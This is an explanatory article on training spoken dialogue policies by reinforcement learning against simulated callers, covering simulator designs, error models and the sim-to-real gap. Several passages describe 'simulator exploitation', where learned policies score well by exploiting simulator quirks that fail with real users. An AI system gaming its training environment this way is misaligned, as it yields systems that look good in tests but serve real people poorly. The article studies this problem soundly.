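# Dialogue policies trained on statistical user simulators and their performance with real users

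## Why spoken dialogue systems were trained on simulated users

A spoken dialogue system is a program that carries out a task, such as booking a flight or finding a restaurant, by talking with a person, usually over the telephone. Each time the caller speaks, the program has to choose what to do next, such as asking for the destination, checking that the caller said "Boston", or looking up flights. The rule it uses to choose is called the dialogue policy. Designers had long written these policies by hand, but from the late 1990s into the 2010s, several research groups tried to learn them by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program takes actions, receives a numerical score and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well.

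Learning a dialogue policy by trial and error takes far more conversations than researchers could get from people, so most groups trained their policies against a user simulator, a program that plays the caller. Simulated callers cost almost nothing, but a policy can do well with them for reasons unrelated to how people behave. It is hard to establish how often that happened and how much it harmed the systems, partly because researchers rarely tested their learned policies on people.

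### What happens in one call

Most of these systems filled slots. A slot is one piece of information the system must obtain, such as a destination city or a price range, before it searches a database and reads out the result. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual design as a chain. A speech recogniser turns sound into words, and a language understanding component turns the words into a dialogue act, which is the coded meaning of the turn, such as inform(destination=Boston). A state tracker updates the system's record of the conversation, the policy picks the next system act from that record, and an output component turns the act into a sentence and then into speech. Mistakes at the start of the chain were common and affected everything after it. Young and colleagues put the word error rate (the recogniser's substitutions,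 deletions and insertions, as a percentage of the words spoken) at 15% to 30% in many real settings, such as public places and cars.

NJFun, a telephone guide to leisure activities in New Jersey, is an example of this chain. Singh, Litman and colleagues built it at AT&T Labs and described it in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2000). It had three slots: activity, location and time of day. One caller, after an open greeting, asked for "um winetasting in Lambertville in the morning". The recogniser garbled the sentence but kept the words NJFun needed to fill all three slots. The policy accepted the activity without confirming it but chose to confirm the other two slots, so the caller had to say yes to Lambertville and to the morning before NJFun searched its database and read out the name of a winery.

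Those two confirmations wasted time, but in another call a confirmation was useful. The caller asked for a historic site in Stanhope, the recogniser's output included the word "zoo", and only a confirmation question revealed the mistake. Later in the same call, NJFun asked for the time of day, the caller answered "Stanhope", and the recogniser returned nothing. NJFun never obtained the town and offered 11 historic sites from all over the state, and the caller rated the conversation "bad".

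A confirmation adds a turn to the conversation, but skipping one risks a wrong answer. Open questions such as "How may I help you?" let a caller fill several slots at once, but the replies are harder to recognise. The best choice depends on the recogniser, the callers and how the conversation has gone so far. NJFun had 42 situations with two reasonable actions in each, which makes 2^42 possible policies, or more than four trillion. A design team can compare only a handful of these by testing them on people.

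### The policy as a decision process

To search so many policies automatically, researchers needed a mathematical description of a conversation. Young and colleagues credit Levin and Pieraccini with the one that became popular, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the system tells apart), a set of actions, a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a numerical reward that the system receives after each action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

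*Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) illustrates the size of the learning problem with a flight-booking task that had four slots: origin, destination, date and time. Each slot could be unknown, known or confirmed, which gave 3^4 = 81 states. For each slot, the system could in one turn request it, confirm it explicitly ("Your destination is New York, is that correct?"), confirm it implicitly while moving on, or leave it out. That gave 4^4 − 1 = 255 actions, excluding the empty turn, and hanging up made 256. The reward was +20 for a completed booking and −1 for every system action, so a booking that took six actions earned 14 and a call that failed after ten earned −10.

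A policy π assigns an action to every state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, meaning the sum of the rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, finds it by keeping a table of values Q(s, a). Each entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After every action the program observes the reward r and the new state s′, and corrects one entry:

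Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new state, and α is a learning rate that falls from 1 towards 0 over training. Suppose the current estimate is 5, the turn costs −1, the highest Q in the new state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The turn then gives a new value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 8, to 5.3. Early in training the program picks actions at random to try everything. Later it takes the action with the highest current estimate about nine times in ten. The finished policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

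The caller's behaviour affects this formula only through r and s′, so Q-learning fits the policy to whatever supplies the replies, whether a person or a program.

A weakness of conventional systems is that they treat the recogniser's best guess as fact. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) system instead keeps a probability for each thing the caller may want and chooses its actions from those probabilities. If the recogniser gives Austin 60% and Boston 40%, a conventional system records only Austin, while a POMDP system keeps both. If the caller then repeats the city and the recogniser gives Boston 70% and Austin 30%, multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling puts Boston ahead at about 61%. Repetition therefore helps, as long as the right answer keeps appearing somewhere in the recogniser's list. Young and colleagues say that even a moderately sized system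 can have more than 10^10 states, so in practice designers reduced the probabilities to a short list of features, typically 5 to 25, and learned the policy on those.

### Too few conversations

The flight-booking task has 81 × 256 = 20,736 pairs of state and action, and Q-learning has to visit the useful ones many times. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues ran 100,000 training cycles for each policy, even though they had ruled out many pointless actions in advance. For POMDP systems, Young and colleagues report around 100,000 dialogues for two learning algorithms. At two minutes a call, 100,000 dialogues would take more than 3,000 hours, much of it spent talking to a system that is still acting more or less at random.

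*A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning of dialogue management* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) reports that a typical corpus of recorded and annotated dialogues held only about a thousand conversations, while even trivial tasks had over 100,000 combinations of state and action. One project it cites worked with about 10^87 states.

A dialogue policy could be trained without a simulator if the problem was small enough. Singh and colleagues trained NJFun on 311 calls from 54 AT&T employees. To do this, they reduced the record of the conversation to 62 states and allowed at most two actions in each, both of which a person would find sensible. Even so, the calls covered the states unevenly. The two greetings were tried 155 and 156 times, but eight states near the end of the dialogue came up fewer than ten times each.

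More recordings would not have solved the whole problem. With a fixed corpus, the natural way to estimate a transition probability is to count:

P(s′ | s, a) ≈ count(s, a, s′) / count(s, a)

If every system in the corpus asked for one slot at a time, the count for "ask for all four slots" is zero, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The corpus contains no evidence of how callers would have reacted to that question. Even a very large corpus may well not contain the best policy. Imitation does not solve this problem, because a program that copies the corpus learns the most frequent action in each state, which need not be the best one.

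Most groups first fitted a user simulator to a corpus of recorded calls, so that it gave the kinds of replies the callers had given, and then ran reinforcement learning against it for as many conversations as they liked. The simulator usually worked with dialogue acts instead of speech, and an error model corrupted those acts to imitate the speech recogniser's mistakes. In their survey, Schatzmann and colleagues saw two advantages besides the unlimited supply of conversations. The policy could learn behaviour that did not appear in the corpus, and designers could change the list of states and retrain without annotating the recordings again.

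Fitting a simulator to a corpus adds no new information about callers. When a policy takes an action that no system in the corpus ever took, the simulator still produces a reply, but that reply comes from its designers' assumptions or from a statistical guess based on other situations. The simulator therefore has the least evidence for the new and possibly better policies that made simulation attractive.

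### Optimism and lost performance

People who worry about simulators often conflate two worries. J_sim(π) is the average return of policy π with simulated users, and J_real(π) is its average return with people. π_sim is a policy trained on a simulator, and π_people is a policy trained on people.

Optimism = J_sim(π_sim) − J_real(π_sim)

Lost performance = J_real(π_people) − J_real(π_sim)

Optimism, the usual meaning of "sim-to-real gap", is how much the simulation overestimates the policy's performance with real callers. Lost performance is how much worse the policy performs with those callers because it was trained on a simulator instead of people. Either can be large while the other is zero, as two invented cases show. Both cases use the reward of +20 for success and −1 per turn.

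In one case, the simulated callers are too easy to understand. The policy always succeeds with them in four turns, for a return of 16. With people it takes seven turns and succeeds 90% of the time, for a return of 18 − 7 = 11. Training on people would have led to the same choices, since no policy can make people speak more clearly. In the other case, the simulated callers answer only the question they have just been asked. The policy learns to ask for one slot at a time and takes eight turns, for a return of 12 with both simulated callers and people. But people would have answered an open question, and a policy trained on them would have finished in four turns.

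| Simulated callers | J_sim(π_sim) | J_real(π_sim) | J_real(π_people) | Optimism | Lost performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy to understand | 16 | 11 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Never volunteer information | 12 | 12 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

Optimism can be measured by testing one policy both in simulation and with people. Lost performance is harder to measure because it requires training a second policy on people. For full-sized POMDP systems, this became practical only around 2011, when *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, by Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that needs far fewer dialogues because it applies what it has learned in one situation to similar ones. The paper argued for training on people because simulators are expensive to build and create a mismatch between training and live use. Early studies of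 this kind used very small problems, according to a 2013 follow-up, *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, by Gašić, Breslin and colleagues. Lost performance can also be negative, because a policy trained with only a few hundred people may be undertrained and perform worse than one trained on a simulator.

### Simulator exploitation and the tests that can reveal it

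Neither invented case involves simulator exploitation, which is learned behaviour that earns reward in simulation only because the simulator differs from people in how it responds. Suppose simulated callers answer four questions at once as readily as they answer one. A policy trained on them will open with all four questions, and it will score well in simulation but worse with people. To show exploitation, a researcher has to identify a particular behaviour and show that it earns reward in simulation but not with people. A drop in score is not enough, because hand-written policies may also do worse with people than in simulation, and they cannot have exploited a simulator they never learned from.

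Young and colleagues warned that POMDP training is "extremely good at exploiting inconsistent behaviour" in a simulator, and that policies with very high simulated scores can easily perform poorly in the field. They gave no figures, so the warning is best read as the judgement of people who had built many such systems.

How strongly a good score suggests that a policy isn't exploiting quirks in its simulator depends on which users, real or simulated, it was tested with. The weakest test uses the same simulator that trained the policy. In 2005 Schatzmann and colleagues called this the standard technique, and objected that it amounts to testing on the training data. Any quirk the policy has learned to exploit is still present during the test and still raises its score, so a good result shows little more than that the learning algorithm worked.

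Testing a policy on a simulator that was not used in training is better than testing it on the training simulator. If the policy depends on a quirk that the second simulator lacks, its score falls. But the two simulators may share the quirk, particularly if one group built both or fitted both to the same corpus, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

Recruited subjects are volunteers or paid crowd workers who carry out tasks set by the researchers. Their speech and confusion are real, but their needs are invented. One NJFun task, for example, asked the subject to imagine being bored at home in Morristown on a rainy afternoon and to find a museum. Young and colleagues expect such artificial goals to bias the results, and they cite evidence that crowd workers do not rate their conversations accurately. Tests on people can also be too small to detect a modest difference, even when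 they are much more realistic than simulations. NJFun's learned policy had 21 test subjects, whereas a simulated comparison that Young and colleagues reproduce used 5,000 dialogues for every point on its graph.

Real callers, members of the public who use a deployed service for their own purposes, provide the strongest test, because nobody has told them what to want or how long to put up with the system. They are also the hardest to get, because a research group needs a commercial partner or a service that the public wants, such as the Pittsburgh bus information line that Carnegie Mellon University opened to other groups' systems. Researchers also don't know what a real caller wanted, so they cannot always tell whether the call succeeded. Asking callers is unreliable, as Young and colleagues point out, because many will say yes just to be polite.

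## How the simulated users worked

Most user simulators took in a system act, such as a request for the destination city, and returned a user act, without any words or speech. In *Consistent Goal-Directed User Model for Realistic Man-Machine Task-Oriented Spoken Dialogue Simulation*, Pietquin (2006) argued that simulating anything below the level of acts would not help to train a policy, because a policy is a rule about acts. He also argued that programs can generate acts much more easily than sentences. In their survey, Schatzmann and colleagues found only a few simulators that produced words or sound, and thought these were hard to transfer to new tasks.

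An ideal simulator would use the probability of every user reply given the conversation so far. A corpus of a thousand calls is too small to estimate those probabilities, because almost every conversation is unique after a few turns. Designers had to replace the full history with something smaller, and their simulators differ mainly in which information they kept.

### Replies that depend only on the last system act

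The bigram simulator, which Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed in 1997, keeps only the last system act:

P(user act | whole conversation) ≈ P(user act | last system act)

The simulator's probabilities come from counting callers' replies in an annotated corpus. If the systems in the corpus asked for the departure city 200 times and callers replied with just a city 150 times, the simulator answers that question with just a city 75% of the time. The simulator contains no knowledge about flights or restaurants, so a designer can fit it to any annotated corpus.

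The model leaves out everything before the last system act, including what the caller wants. In an example from Schatzmann and colleagues, a simulated caller flying from New York answers New York again when asked for the destination. Pietquin gives a longer example from a train-booking task. The simulated caller asks to go to Paris and gives Brussels as the departure city. When the system reads this back, the caller objects that the departure city is Paris, and then confirms a journey from Paris to Paris.

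Conversations like this can go on for a long time, and Pietquin noticed that their average length changes with the number of possible answers to a question. This is probably because the simulated caller picks a new answer at random each time a question is repeated. With 50 cities, two answers agree only one time in 50, but with two ticket classes they agree half the time.

Confirmation questions also don't work with bigram callers. A real caller says yes to "Boston, is that correct?" when the system has understood correctly and no when it hasn't. A bigram caller says yes as often as callers in the corpus did after that kind of question, whether or not Boston is right, so a policy trained on such callers can't learn to use confirmations to check for misunderstandings.

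In later work, Levin, Eckert and Pieraccini kept the dependence on the last system act but estimated probabilities only for sensible pairs of question and answer, and set all the others to zero. After a request for slot i, for example, their model uses two kinds of probability:

P(provide slot i | request slot i)

P(provide slot k | request slot i), where k is some other slot

The first number measures how cooperative the caller is, and the second how much the caller volunteers. If they are 0.9 and 0.3 in a flight-booking task, a caller asked for the departure city gives it nine times in ten, and gives the destination, with or without the departure city, three times in ten. According to Pietquin, similar parameters cover replies to the greeting, to confirmations and to requests to relax a condition. He attributes the change to the lack of a corpus good enough to estimate the full bigram model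 accurately.

The Levin model is easy to estimate and interpret, but it assumes ordinary slot-filling conversations, so the designer needs new parameters for a system that does anything else. The simulated user also still contradicts itself, because the model chooses each reply without considering any of the earlier ones.

### Giving the simulated caller a goal

Scheffler and Young dealt with the contradictions by giving the simulated caller an explicit goal that stays the same for the whole call. The goal is a table of slots and values, with a marker for the status of each. Before any simulation can run, the designer maps every path a caller might take through the conversation as a network. At some junctions the caller's next step is random, with probabilities estimated from data, and at others it depends on the goal.

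Schatzmann and colleagues illustrate this with a cinema-booking system. At one junction, the simulated caller randomly either mumbles something incomprehensible or continues. At the next, the caller's goal determines whether they ask for a list of films or for the showtimes. The caller's behavior can therefore vary randomly while the goal stays the same.

Scheffler and Young (1999) also estimated the system's recognition and understanding errors from data. *Corpus-Based Dialogue Simulation for Automatic Strategy Learning and Evaluation* (Scheffler and Young, 2001) used data from a prototype dialogue system. The prototype could also partly automate drawing the network, but someone still had to decide which junctions were random and which depended on the goal. This ties the simulator closely to one task and one range of system behaviour. A designer has to extend the network before a policy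 can try anything outside it.

Pietquin wanted consistent callers without the network. He took the Levin probabilities and made them depend on a goal and a simple memory:

P(provide slot i | request slot i, goal, memory)

His train-booking example has five slots: departure city, arrival city, departure time, arrival time and class. The goal gives each slot a value and a priority. The caller wants to travel from Brussels to Paris in business class, leaving at 8:30 and arriving at 13:00. The arrival time has high priority and the departure time has low priority. The memory is a count of how many times the system has asked for each slot.

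Each system turn sets off three steps. The simulated caller updates the counters, then revises the goal if the new information calls for it, and then chooses a reply. Pietquin writes this as a product, here slightly simplified:

P(reply, goal, memory | system turn) = P(memory | system turn) × P(goal | memory) × P(reply | goal, memory, system turn)

The middle term allows for a change of goal, although the goal does not change in his example.

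Pietquin tested the model against a system that greeted the caller and then chose its acts at random. When the system asked whether a later arrival would be acceptable, the simulated caller refused because the arrival time had high priority. The caller hung up after the system asked for the arrival city too many times. The counters that track repeated questions are the closest the model comes to representing satisfaction, and they record only one source of annoyance. Schatzmann and colleagues report that Pietquin left a proper model of satisfaction to future work.

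The printed dialogue also contains a mistake, because the caller's goal is Paris but the caller answers yes when the system asks to confirm Brussels as the arrival city. The coded version of the question names no city, so the mistake may be only in the sentences that Pietquin added for readers.

Conditioning the simulated user's behaviour on a goal and a memory multiplies the number of probabilities to estimate, and there was too little annotated data to estimate them all. Pietquin says he had to set some of the parameters by hand, while Schatzmann and colleagues say he set all of them. Either way, the designer's judgement about people determined important parts of the simulated user's behaviour, possibly including when it hangs up.

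### Longer histories instead of goals

In *Learning User Simulations for Information State Update Dialogue Systems*, Georgila, Henderson and Lemon (2005) returned to models that could be estimated entirely from data. They used 697 dialogues from the Communicator corpus, a collection of calls to American flight-booking systems. These dialogues involved 97 people and four systems. The corpus did not record what the callers had wanted, so the simulators did not model users' goals.

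An n-gram simulator extends the bigram model. It takes the last n − 1 acts by either side and picks the next user act from those that followed the same sequence in the corpus. The values of n tested ranged from 2 to 5. If a sequence never occurs in the corpus, the simulator can drop the oldest act and search for the shorter sequence.

The longer history matters even within a single turn, because systems often do several things at once, such as confirming the cities and asking for a date. A bigram includes only the last of these acts. Georgila and colleagues calculated that a bigram covers the complete system turn in 37% of cases, compared with 66% for a 3-gram and 94% for a 5-gram. But any particular long sequence is rare in a corpus, which limits how large n can be.

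Their other design replaces the sequence of acts with a long list of facts about the conversation, such as whether the caller has given the destination and whether the system has confirmed it. This list, written f(s) for a conversation in state s, has 290 entries, most of them 0 or 1. Each of the 48 possible user acts a has a list of weights w(a), which training adjusts to match the corpus. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for each act, and the scores become probabilities:

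P(a | s) = exp(w(a) · f(s)) / Σ exp(w(b) · f(s))

The sum runs over all user acts b. If there were only two possible acts, with scores of 2 and 1, the simulator would choose them 73% and 27% of the time. Unlike n-grams, the model can learn from conversations that are similar but not identical to the present one. It also uses the whole call, because the list includes facts about earlier turns.

A follow-up paper, *User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Georgila, Henderson and Lemon, 2006), used the full 2001 corpus of 1,683 dialogues. The 2005 simulators could produce only one act per turn, but the new ones chose from 522 combinations of acts, so a caller could give a date and a time together. The list of facts grew to 1,282. The paper also introduced "advanced" n-grams, which attach a flag to each act in the sequence. The flag is 1 if the slots concerned are filled and confirmed, and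 0 otherwise. A caller is unlikely to repeat a destination that the system has already confirmed, and the flag lets a short n-gram imitate this effect of having a goal without representing the goal itself.

These simulators choose acts such as "provide the destination" without choosing a particular city. As a result, the simulated caller never asks for a trip from New York to New York, but it also can't check whether the system recognized its destination correctly.

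### The agenda-based simulator

The models of Georgila and colleagues need a corpus from a similar task, which a group building a new system often doesn't have. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007), in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, built a simulator with so few parameters that a designer could set them by hand. The agenda-based simulator became a standard baseline, and *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation* (2018) still compared a neural network simulator with it.

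The simulated caller's state S has two parts, an agenda A and a goal G, and the goal has two parts of its own:

S = (A, G) and G = (C, R)

C holds the constraints the venue must satisfy, such as being a bar in the centre. R holds the requests, which are the details the caller wants to find out, such as the name and phone number. The agenda is a stack of pending user acts, with the most urgent on top. At the start of a call, the simulator draws a random goal from the system's database, turns each constraint into an inform act and each request into a request act, and puts a goodbye at the bottom of the stack.

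To speak, the simulated caller removes, or pops, the top n acts from the stack and delivers them together. If the stack contains N acts and A[N] is the top one, the probability of a user act u is

P(u | A, G) = δ(u, A[N − n + 1 … N]) · P(n | A, G)

where δ is 1 if u consists of exactly those top n acts and 0 otherwise. So the only random choice at this step is n, which represents how much initiative the caller takes. A caller who usually pops one act gives one piece of information at a time, while a larger n produces callers who say most of what they want in one sentence. For the hand-set version, Schatzmann and colleagues let n ignore the state of the stack and recommended any distribution that strongly favours small numbers.

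When the system replies, the simulator updates the goal and then the stack. It fills a request with what the system has just said if that information matches the constraints, and otherwise leaves the request as it is. The simulator can also add a constraint, change the value of one (for example to "don't care"), or leave the constraints alone. The probabilities of these changes depend on yes-or-no facts, such as whether the system has asked about a slot or reported that nothing in the database matches.

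Each item in the system's act then puts, or pushes, one new act onto the stack. If M is the number of items and m(i) is the i-th of them, the probability of a particular set of pushes is a product:

P(pushed acts | system act, G) = P(push 1 | m(1), G) × … × P(push M | m(M), G)

If an item contradicts the goal, the push might be a denial or a correction, and if an item is a request for a slot, the push is usually the answer. If the caller doesn't react, the push is empty. Finally, a fixed clean-up step removes duplicates, empty acts and requests the system has already answered.

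### A bar search with the stack at each turn

*Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* (Schatzmann, Thomson and Young) includes a short dialogue in which the simulated caller is looking for a central bar that serves beer and wants its name, address and phone number. The table shows the stack just before each of the caller's five turns. The acts in bold are those the caller pops and says in that turn.

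| Stack | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | **inform(type=bar)** | **negate(drinks=beer)** | **affirm()** | **request(phone)** | **bye()** |
| 2 | **inform(drinks=beer)** | inform(price=cheap) | **inform(price=cheap)** | bye() | |
| 3 | inform(area=central) | inform(area=central) | **inform(area=central)** | | |
| 4 | request(name) | request(name) | request(name) | | |
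| 5 | request(address) | request(address) | request(address) | | |
| 6 | request(phone) | request(phone) | request(phone) | | |
| 7 | bye() | bye() | bye() | | |

In turn 1, n is 2, so the caller asks for a bar serving beer and withholds the location. The system mistakes this for a request for a wine bar and asks about the price range. The system's act has two items, so the simulator pushes two acts, a correction and an answer about the price. The goal did not include a price, so the simulator adds "cheap" to the constraints.

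In turn 2, n is 1, so the caller says only that it should be beer, and the answer about the price stays on the stack. The system checks that it is looking for a bar serving beer, which pushes a yes onto the stack. In turn 3, n is 3, so the caller says yes, asks for something cheap and mentions the town centre. The price answer had been on the stack for a full turn, and the location since the start of the call. A bigram simulator would have lost both as soon as the system moved on.

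The system then offers a bar called Murphy's and says which square it is on. That fills two of the three requests, so the clean-up step deletes them from the stack. The caller asks for the phone number in turn 4, gets it and says goodbye in turn 5.

The stack is especially useful early in training, when the policy still chooses its acts more or less at random. Schatzmann and colleagues point out that random system behaviour produces dialogue histories that no corpus contains. An n-gram simulator then has little data for predicting the user's next act, but an agenda-based caller can ignore an irrelevant question and continue with the next act on the stack.

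In the example, the simulated caller had no opinion about price until the system asked, and then had a definite one. Real callers may have no preference, or may not understand why the system asked. The designer's probabilities affect how often simulated callers make up a preference instead of saying they don't care, and therefore how useful extra questions seem during training.

### Learning the agenda's parameters from recordings

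Schatzmann and colleagues set everything in the 2007 version by hand: the distribution of n, the probabilities of the pushes and the rules for changing the goal. They trained a POMDP policy on these simulated callers and tried it on 40 recruited subjects. They then wanted to estimate the parameters from the recordings of that trial, but the recordings contain only what the callers said, and a caller's mental stack, if it exists, cannot be observed.

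The number of possible stacks was another obstacle. The task had about 1,000 different user acts, about 1,000 system acts and around 10^7 possible goals. A table with the probability of every new stack, given every old stack, system act and goal, would need at least 10^50 entries. Since the system's turn can only push acts onto the stack, Schatzmann and colleagues modelled only the pushes, which left about 10^13 entries. They then sorted the situations into 20 types, such as "the system confirms a value that agrees with the goal", and the pushes into 20 types, such as "give the value of the requested slot". This left 20 × 20 = 400 probabilities, few enough to estimate from 160 dialogues.

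An example shows how the 400 numbers produce a new stack. Suppose the system correctly confirms the area and asks for the price range in the same turn. In the paper's illustration, the confirmation leads to a plain yes with probability 0.3, a yes that repeats the value with probability 0.4, and nothing with probability 0.3. The question leads to an answer with probability 0.5, information about another slot with probability 0.4, and nothing with probability 0.1. The probability of pushing a plain yes and the price range is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If two other slots are available, each gets half of the 0.4, so the probability of pushing a plain yes and one particular other slot is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

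To estimate the numbers, Schatzmann and colleagues used expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting a model when part of the process is hidden. It starts from arbitrary probabilities and works through each recorded dialogue as follows:

1. List every possible starting stack for the caller's goal. The order of the acts is unknown, so three constraints and three requests give 3! × 3! = 36 stacks.
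2. At each system turn, extend every stack with all the pushes that the model allows.
3. At each user turn, discard every stack from which the recorded user act could not have been popped, and merge stacks that have become identical.
4. At the end of the call, work out how probable each surviving sequence of stacks is under the current parameters.

Each push probability then becomes a ratio of expected counts:

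new P(push | situation) = expected number of times that push followed that situation / expected number of times that situation arose

If two explanations of a dialogue remain and one is three times as likely as the other, the algorithm counts each push in the more likely one as 0.75 of an occurrence and each push in the other as 0.25. It then repeats the procedure with the new probabilities and converges after a few rounds.

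Estimating n was much simpler. Schatzmann and colleagues counted how many items each recorded user act contained, typically between none and six, and used those frequencies in every situation. They updated the goal with two fixed rules instead of learning the updates. One rule fills a request when the system supplies the information without contradicting the constraints, and the other adds a constraint whenever the system asks about a slot.

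The trained simulator is still partly hand-made, because its creators chose the 20 types of situation, the 20 types of push and the rules for the goal, then used data to set the numbers. In an early comparison, the trained version resembled real calls more closely than the hand-set one, but Schatzmann and colleagues left open whether training with it would also produce better policies.

The recordings were also a biased sample, because they came from the 2007 trial, in which the system ran the policy trained on the hand-set simulator. The 400 numbers therefore describe how 40 people reacted to that policy.

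### Imitating the speech recogniser

None of the agenda's machinery makes the system mishear anything. In the bar dialogue, the wine bar had to come from the error model.

*Modelling User Behaviour in the HIS-POMDP Dialogue Manager* explains that a POMDP system uses the recogniser's whole ranked list of hypotheses, each with a confidence score. The error model therefore has to produce realistic lists and scores, whereas for a conventional system it would only need to replace the occasional dialogue act with a wrong one.

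*Bayesian Dialogue System for the Let's Go Spoken Dialogue Challenge*, by Thomson, Yu and colleagues, describes a bus information system built at Cambridge for a 2010 challenge based on the Pittsburgh telephone service. The team wrote the policy by hand and used an agenda-based simulator with hand-set probabilities only to test the system during development. Their compact error model has three settings: an error rate r, a list length N = 3, and a variability V = 32.

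For each user turn, the model draws N + 1 confidence scores from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of numbers that add up to 1. It uses these scores as probabilities to choose a position from 1 to N + 1 for the true user act. Hand-written rules fill the other positions with altered versions of the act. The model then drops the last item and passes the other N (here, three) to the dialogue system, so the system does not receive the true act if it was in the last position.

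The Dirichlet distribution needs a parameter for each position, and the published formula for these parameters seems to contain a misprint. It gives the top position the value V × r. With an error rate of zero, the true act would then never come first, although the paper's own simulations had success rates close to 100% when errors were rare. The intended parameters were probably

V × (1 − r, (r − r²)/(N − 1), …, (r − r²)/(N − 1), r²)

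which add up to V, as the printed ones do. With r = 0.3 and N = 3, the true act comes first 70% of the time, is second or third 21% of the time and is missing from the list 9% of the time. V controls how much the scores vary between turns. At V = 32, the top score has an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of about 0.08. At V = 4, the standard deviation would be about 0.2, so the system would see many more turns in which the recogniser looked very sure or very unsure.

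This method gives each position a confidence score equal to the probability that the true act is placed there, so a hypothesis with a score of 0.6 is correct 60% of the time. The simulation therefore provides ideal conditions for a POMDP system, which multiplies these scores together as if they were true probabilities. A real recogniser may be overconfident, and the simulation would not prepare a policy for that.

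The simulated errors are also independent of one another. If the system mishears a street name, it has the same chance of hearing it correctly when it asks again, so repetition almost always helps eventually. With real callers, the cause of an error often persists, so someone with a bad line or an unusual accent is likely to be misheard again in the same way.

The error rate also does not depend on what the system has just asked. In practice, replies to open questions are harder to recognise, which Schatzmann and colleagues cite as a major reason for asking narrow ones. Using one error rate for all questions therefore makes open questions look better in simulation than they should.

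Some groups modelled recognition errors differently. *A probabilistic framework for dialog simulation and optimal strategy learning* (Pietquin and Dutoit, 2006) based them on how similarly words are articulated, so that a city's name was more likely to be confused with one that sounds like it. Georgila and colleagues drew each simulated turn's word error rate from those in their corpus, where the recogniser had made no mistakes in about 70% of turns and got everything wrong in about 10%.

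Georgila and colleagues trained their 2006 simulators on the speech recognisers' output instead of what the callers had said, so the simulators reproduced recognition errors without a separate error model. The simulated errors can depend on the question, because the simulator learns what recognisers typically returned after each kind of system act. However, a designer cannot adjust the error rate, because the errors of the old Communicator recognisers are mixed in with the callers' behaviour.

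### What the designs assume about callers

Explicit goals removed the contradictions of the bigram simulator, but real people are less consistent than a simulated caller with a table of fixed values. Schatzmann and colleagues describe a caller who starts with a vague idea of a cheap flight to Madrid at Christmas and works out the details during the call. The same person might ask for a window seat, then give it up on hearing that the aisle seats are much cheaper. The early goal-based simulators had no good way to represent how the system's replies can change what a caller wants.

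Simulators also represent differences between people poorly, because one fitted to a whole corpus tends to produce an average caller. Suppose 30% of callers always give all their details at once and the other 70% always give one at a time. A simulator that makes a fresh random choice every turn will instead make every caller give full details 30% of the time. A policy trained on these callers cannot learn to recognise an expert from the first reply and speed up, because the first reply doesn't help predict the second. Schatzmann and colleagues wanted future simulators to keep traits such as expertise and cooperativeness constant within a call.

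The table lists what each design assumes. "Separate" in the last column means that the caller model contains no recognition errors, so the answer depends on the error model the designer adds.

| Design | Cooperativeness | Patience | Consistency | Variety | Do errors depend on the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram | As in the corpus after the same system act | Never runs down, as there is no memory | None | Random replies from one average caller | Separate |
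| Levin | A few probabilities for answering and volunteering | Never runs down, as there is no memory | None | Random replies from one average caller | Separate |
| Scheffler and Young | Probabilities from data at random junctions | Only if the network has a path for giving up | Fixed goal | Different goals, but only the paths in the network | Modelled from a prototype system's errors |
| Pietquin | Largely set by hand | Can hang up after repeated questions | Fixed goal with priorities in the published example | Different goals and priorities | Separate; confusions follow similarity of sound in Pietquin and Dutoit's model |
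| Georgila and colleagues, 2005 | As in the corpus after similar histories | As in the corpus after similar histories | No goal; recent acts or a list of facts instead | Random replies from one average caller | No; error rates follow the corpus as a whole |
| Georgila and colleagues, 2006 | As in the corpus after similar histories | As in the corpus after similar histories | No goal; flags for confirmed slots in the advanced n-grams | Random replies from one average caller | Yes, as far as the training data reflect it |
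| Agenda-based, set by hand | High; the caller pursues the goal and corrects mistakes | No rule for hanging up early in the 2007 description | Follows the goal, which changes only by set rules | Different goals and a random number of acts per turn | Separate; no in the Let's Go version |
| Agenda-based, trained | Push probabilities from 160 dialogues | Only as far as the push types allow | Follows the goal, which changes by two fixed rules | Different goals, but the same probabilities for everyone | Separate |

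## How learned policies exploited simulators: the 2005 Cambridge experiment

Before 2005, researchers usually tested a policy on the simulator that had trained it. *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Frampton and Lemon, 2009) reviewed three of the best-known projects, by Levin and colleagues, Pietquin and Renals, and Scheffler and Young, and noted that none had tried its policy on people. According to *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006), groups typically fitted the test simulator to a part of the corpus that the training simulator had not used. The test simulator still had the same design, and so the same design flaws. *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Paek, 2006) called testing on the training simulator "essentially cheating".

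Paek relied on an experiment that Schatzmann and colleagues ran at Cambridge in 2005. They fitted three simulators to the same recorded calls, trained one policy on each simulator, and tested every policy on all three. They also looked at what the policies had learned to do, which was at least as informative as the scores.

### Three simulators fitted to the same calls

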